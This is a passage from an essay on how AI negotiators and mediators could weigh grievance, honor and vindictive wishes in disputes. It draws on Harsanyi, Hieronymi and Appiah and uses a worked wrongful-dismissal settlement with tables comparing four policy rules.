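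Harsanyi therefore excluded "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice." He thought that moral obligations rest on general goodwill and sympathy toward other people, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of ill will. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality is not counted. With the buyer's 30 points removed, the seller's loss of 20 determines the outcome. Harsanyi notes that J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, took the opposite view.

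Resentment looks out of place on the list. Hieronymi argues that someone can resent a wrong without wanting the wrongdoer to suffer, and may only want an apology. She traces the confusion of resentment with malice to Bishop Butler, the 18th-century preacher, who first described resentment as a weapon against injury and then wrote as if it were the same as malice. Harsanyi himself wasn't consistent about resentment. When he discusses how people learn their preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says that we have good reasons to resent a bad teacher, but that it makes no sense to extend the resentment to a stranger who has the teacher's accent.

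His argument is more convincing as a case against the wish to hurt someone, whatever feeling produces it. It gives no reason to exclude a wish for the truth, an apology or repayment. These wishes are harder to tell apart in practice because spite and the enforcement of a norm can lead to the same choice, as in the Ultimatum Game. A worker who would give up $1,000 to get a manager fired might want to protect colleagues or to get revenge, and may not know which. Some philosophers also think a desire for payback is part of resentment.

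To help find out whether a worker wants acknowledgment, an agent can ask, "If the manager admitted everything and felt no shame at all, would that be enough?" A worker who wants acknowledgment can say yes, though they may reasonably doubt that an admission without shame would be sincere. If the worker says the embarrassment is the whole point, they want something other than acknowledgment.

Harsanyi's theory describes what an impartial, sympathetic observer would approve of. That observer's position is fairly close to a mediator's, although a mediator helps the parties decide and has no mandate to maximize anything. An AI negotiator is openly partial, so the exclusion may seem not to apply to it.

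But the argument about goodwill applies to helpers, including negotiators. A negotiator's loyalty to the buyer, however strong, can't oblige it to hurt the seller for the buyer's pleasure. It can still respect a refusal. If a user turns down 2 out of 10 in the Ultimatum Game from spite, it can carry out the decision, since nobody owes the other player a deal. But it shouldn't count the other player's loss as a benefit and try to increase it.

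### Codes of honor

Honor raises a further difficulty because an honor code defines both what counts as an insult and how people must respond. Longabaugh (2025), in *An Inquiry into Honor*, notes honor's historical ties to violence, social hierarchy and oppressive ideologies. Demetriou (2020), in *Honour*, suggests that philosophers have neglected honor partly because of doubts about its morality.

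The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who has tried to defend the idea of honor, defined it in an interview with Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code. The code can change while people still care about honor. In 1829, the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, Britain's prime minister, of dishonesty and refused to apologize. They fought a duel with pistols, in which Wellington missed and Winchilsea fired into the air. Dueling was already illegal and contrary to Christian teaching, and killing the earl would at least have lost Wellington his office, but a gentleman's honor required the risk. Later, a man who challenged someone to a duel looked ridiculous.

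Footbinding in China disappeared even faster. In one rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to zero in 1919. Moral objections to footbinding were very old, but Appiah thinks the practice ended when educated Chinese concluded that it was bringing their country into contempt.

A historian of slavery, reviewing Appiah's book *The Honor Code* for The New York Review of Books, doubts that honor explains as much as Appiah claims. The reviewer thinks dueling could not have ended without changes in social class, which gave old moral arguments new force. On British slavery, which Appiah also discusses, the reviewer emphasizes religious change and a new sensitivity to suffering.

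Even on the historian's more cautious account, honor codes can change, and some already include peaceful options. Critics of dueling argued that refusing a challenge took more courage than accepting one. If a user says that honor requires a public fight, an agent could ask what else would satisfy it, such as a retraction in front of the same audience or a statement from someone both sides respect. This seems more promising than lecturing the user on why honor is outdated.

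Tamler Sommers goes further in defending honor, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Why Honor Matters, by Tamler Sommers*. He thinks Western societies have become too isolated, cautious and punitive, and that honor encourages courage and community. He favors restorative justice, which gives victims a say in charges and sentences, even if similar crimes then lead to different results. He also defends some revenge because honorable avengers take personal risks and show loyalty. Metapsychology's *Why Honor Matters* adds that he thinks retributive and utilitarian theories wrongly dismiss the desire for personal revenge as primitive.

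Even if this argument is right, it doesn't apply to revenge by software. An agent that posts a hundred hostile reviews on its user's behalf risks nothing and shows no courage. It also removes the danger that might have made the user reconsider.

Sommers would limit honor by human rights and liberal norms. His reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine finds it odd that honor should need outside limits. Perhaps some honor codes are better than others by the standard of honor itself, but Sommers offers no theory for telling them apart. The reviewer also notes that Sommers's revival of honor leaves out chastity and fecundity, which traditional honor cultures demanded of women, and wonders whether honor ever required them.

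An AI mediator has to act before philosophers finish that theory. Suppose two feuding families agree that honor will be satisfied if a daughter leaves university and marries a man they choose. Both families prefer this to continued fighting, so a mediator that counted only their stated wishes would consider it a success. But the daughter isn't a party to the negotiation, and she would lose her place at university and her choice of husband. The mediator should refuse to help with the settlement, for much the same reason Harsanyi gave against helping one person hurt another. Brazil's Supreme Court set a similar limit in 2023, when it ruled the "legitimate defense of honor" argument unconstitutional in jury trials for femicide.

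Honor practices involving women aren't always imposed on them. Cetinkaya (2024), in *Re-theorising namûs beyond honour*, argues that women who live by the honor practice called namûs actively cultivate it, and that "crime," "oppression" and "patriarchy" can't fully explain it. If a woman asks for a private hearing or wants her photograph kept out of a settlement because of her honor, a mediator should give that wish the same weight as anyone else's. Because a relative may claim to speak for her, it should ask her directly and in private, though fear may still shape her answer.

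### People who ask for too little

Suppose two warehouse workers lose their jobs because of the same false accusation. One demands an apology and $40,000. The other has lost several jobs this way, says that these things happen, and asks for a week's pay. An agent that judges grievances only by what people state will treat the second worker's grievance as smaller, although the wrong is the same.

Hieronymi says that people can stop protesting a wrong by conceding that they deserved it, by deciding that nobody could expect better of the wrongdoer, or by telling themselves that their own record is too poor for them to complain. None of these thoughts makes the act less wrong, and long experience of bad treatment could make all of them come easily.

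A negotiator can tell its user what the law may entitle them to and what people in similar cases have received, then ask again what they want. A mediator can give the same information to both sides, which is less likely to look like coaching. Neither should tell the worker how angry to be. Some people just want a week's pay and a quick end to the matter, and an agent that kept searching for hidden resentment would make their lives worse.

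### People who complain loudly

The opposite problem arises if an agent gives more weight to stronger feelings. Harsanyi thought that intensely felt desires should have priority, other things being equal. He argued that one sign of a strong desire is a willingness to take sizable risks for it, and he didn't propose measuring desires by how loudly people express them. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, the prize must matter to them at least 1,000 times as much as the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money.

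An agent could measure a grievance by the risk a person would take to have it addressed. Suppose a worker is equally happy with a guaranteed $30,000 and a gamble with a 75% chance of both $30,000 and a written apology, and a 25% chance of neither. If getting neither has a value of zero, the apology makes the $30,000 settlement worth 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as much to the worker.

This method gives less of an advantage to people who shout, but it penalizes the poor. A worker who needs the $30,000 for rent can't reasonably risk it, even if the apology matters to them enormously, while a wealthy colleague with a milder grievance could accept worse odds. People could also exaggerate the risk they would take, just as they can feign demands for an apology, because they lose nothing by accepting a hypothetical gamble.

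Harsanyi preferred to judge general rules rather than individual acts. He argued that we should evaluate a moral rule on the assumption that everybody knows it, because people adjust their behavior to what they expect. A single mediator who gives way to an especially upset person may do no harm. But software makers choose general rules, whether they mean to or not. If a company's AI mediator gave way to upset people in a million disputes, people would learn to sound upset, and those who couldn't or wouldn't would be at a disadvantage.

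A mediator can use the intensity of a grievance to decide what to ask about without using it to decide who gets what. If one party is furious about a single clause, the mediator should find out why, because the answer may reveal a serious wrong. The mediator should examine the quieter party's complaint just as carefully.

### Whether a neutral mediator can judge a wrong

If only justified grievances deserve weight, somebody has to decide which ones are justified. A mediator that says "the company wronged you" has taken a side, and the company may reasonably stop trusting it. An AI mediator would also be deciding from a chat and whatever documents the parties chose to upload.

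Refusing to judge isn't always neutral either. If a worker says "they forged my time sheets" and the mediator replies "I understand that you feel wronged," the mediator has turned a factual claim into one about the worker's feelings. This is a form of the pacification that critics of mediation complain about.

A mediator can do more than soothe the parties; it can help them judge the alleged wrong themselves. It can ask the company whether anyone altered the time sheets, who knew, and whether the manager had another reason for the dismissal. Strawson's excuses are a fair guide to which answers matter. The mediator can also get the parties to agree on a standard before they agree on the facts by asking, "If the records turn out to be wrong, would you both accept that the company should say so in writing?" If they say yes, they can let someone they both trust examine the records.

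Forgiveness is also for the parties to decide, so a mediator that tells a worker it's time to forgive is making the worker's decision for them. Many philosophers hold that only the victim of a wrong can forgive it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some warn that forgiving too readily can amount to condoning the wrong.

### The dismissed worker

Suppose an employer dismisses a worker for falsifying time sheets. The worker says the accusation is false and wants a written admission that the dismissal was wrong. They would settle for $40,000 without the admission or $25,000 with it, so the admission is worth $15,000 to them. The employer would pay up to $60,000 without an admission but only $35,000 with one, so avoiding it is worth $25,000 to the employer. Of that, $10,000 is the expected cost of claims by other workers who might use the admission, and the other $15,000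 is for reputation and pride.

If AI agents ignore grievance and honor, they can fail both sides. Offered $45,000 without the letter or $35,000 with it, the worker's agent takes the larger sum, though the worker would have valued the other deal at $50,000. The employer's agent makes the opposite mistake when it chooses between paying $48,000 without a letter and $30,000 with one. It adds $10,000 for future claims and agrees to the letter, but the employer puts the total cost of that deal at $55,000. A mediator with the same policy would look for a sum between $40,000 and $60,000, which could work unless the worker wouldn't give up the admission at any price.

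Agents that treat these wishes only as means would bargain more cleverly. The worker's agent would demand the letter because the employer hates the idea, then trade the letter away for more money. If that got the worker $58,000, the worker would be better off than with any deal that included the letter. But the agent would just as readily swap $35,000 and the letter for $36,000 without it. The employer's agent might offer a warm letter that admits nothing, so that the worker would mistake it for an admission and accept $25,000. The mediator would support whichever version the two sides would sign soonest.

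An agent that counts grievance and honor as stakes in their own right would ask each side what the letter must contain. Perhaps the worker mostly wants the company to withdraw the accusation about the time sheets. Suppose a letter that only withdraws the accusation is worth $12,000 to the worker and costs the employer $5,000.

| Settlement | Least the worker would take | Most the employer would pay | Difference |
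|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Full admission of wrongful dismissal | $25,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Letter withdrawing the accusation | $28,000 | $55,000 | $27,000 |

The narrower letter leaves the two sides the most to share. With a payment of $41,000, the worker gets $13,000 more than their minimum and the employer pays $14,000 less than its maximum. Counting the worker's grievance doesn't guarantee the full admission, though, because the employer's reluctance to give it also counts and is larger in dollar terms.

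Measuring the letter's value in money makes the result depend on how much money each party has. A worker who is behind on rent may be unable to give up more than $15,000 for the letter, while a company can easily pay $25,000 to avoid it. If the same worker had savings and would give up $30,000, the full admission would beat the deal with no letter, although nobody's conduct had changed. A mediator should therefore show the parties all three packages and let them choose, instead of treating the largest difference as the right answer.

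It should also matter whose pride the employer's agent is protecting. Some philosophers think a company can hold beliefs and make decisions as a group, but it's more doubtful that a company can feel anything. The manager who dismissed the worker may be the one who would find the letter humiliating. If so, the agent is spending the company's money to spare the manager's feelings, and it should check that the company wants this.

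Whether the accusation is true also matters. Appiah distinguishes receiving respect from being entitled to it, citing the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who won respect by donating money he didn't have. An employer that knows the accusation is false is paying to keep respect it doesn't deserve. Its agent may still bargain for a settlement without an admission but can't honestly repeat the accusation. If the employer sincerely believes the accusation, a full admission would be a lie that the worker had paid for. Harsanyi observed that people want actual respect, not the illusion of it, so the worker may decide that a letter the employer doesn't believe isn't worth $15,000.

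### Four possible rules

A developer could have its agents give weight to whatever users state, only to what users still want after informed reflection, only to claims to acknowledgment and repair, or to everything except aims to humiliate another person. These rules differ most in how they treat awkward wishes.

| Wish | As stated | After informed reflection | Acknowledgment and repair only | Everything except humiliation |
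|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker wants a written admission | Counts | Counts if the worker still wants it | Counts | Counts |
| The worker wants the manager to cry in front of the staff | Counts | Counts if the worker still wants it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| The employer wants to avoid embarrassment | Counts | Counts if the employer still wants it | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A worker used to bad treatment asks for nothing | Nothing to count | A wish may emerge | Nothing to count | Nothing to count |

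Counting what users state is easy to build and respects their choices, but it would have the agent pursue the tears.

Informed reflection corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs. Harsanyi gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he believes it is the best one. If he knew the facts, he would prefer the drug that works. Similarly, a worker might want the admission because they expect it to help them find another job. But if the settlement is confidential, future employers will never see the admission, and a good reference would help more.

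Nobody can observe what a person would want with full information, and Harsanyi calls such preferences theoretical constructs. The danger is that an agent could decide that a calmer, wiser version of its user would take the cash. To prevent this, it should supply the missing facts and then accept the user's answer. Harsanyi himself accepted surprising answers, such as Freud's refusal of strong painkillers during his painful last illness because he preferred to think in torment than not to think clearly. A worker who has seen all the facts and still wants the letter more than $15,000 deserves the same respect. Reflection doesn't solve every problem, however, since some people remain vindictive after careful thought.

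A rule that counts only claims to acknowledgment and repair excludes vindictiveness and fits Hieronymi's account of resentment. But it gives no weight to an honest employer's wish to settle without embarrassment, or to a seller's wish to back down without looking weak. It also leads a mediator to favor whichever party presents itself as the victim before anyone knows who was wronged.

A mediator who refuses only demands meant to humiliate avoids that bias, because they can apply the rule to both parties without deciding who was right. The worker can't demand tears, and the employer can't make the worker sign a groveling statement to get the money. The rule concerns a demand's aim, so an accurate public correction still deserves weight if the worker wants it to clear their name, even if it badly embarrasses the manager. Some people's standing depends on degrading others. The slaveholders in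 Appiah's history felt honorable partly because the people they enslaved had no honor, and no mediator should help anyone preserve that kind of standing.

The most workable policy seems to be for the agent to ask users what they want, give them the facts they lack, ask again, and give weight to the second answer unless what they want is to humiliate someone. A negotiator would weigh only its own user's answers when choosing between deals, while a mediator would consider both parties' answers when suggesting packages. When an agent refuses part of a demand, it should say so. The jersey buyer's agent could tell its user, "I'll ask for a public apology and a correction, but I won't ask the seller to kneel." The buyer can then accept that or make the demand without the agent's help.
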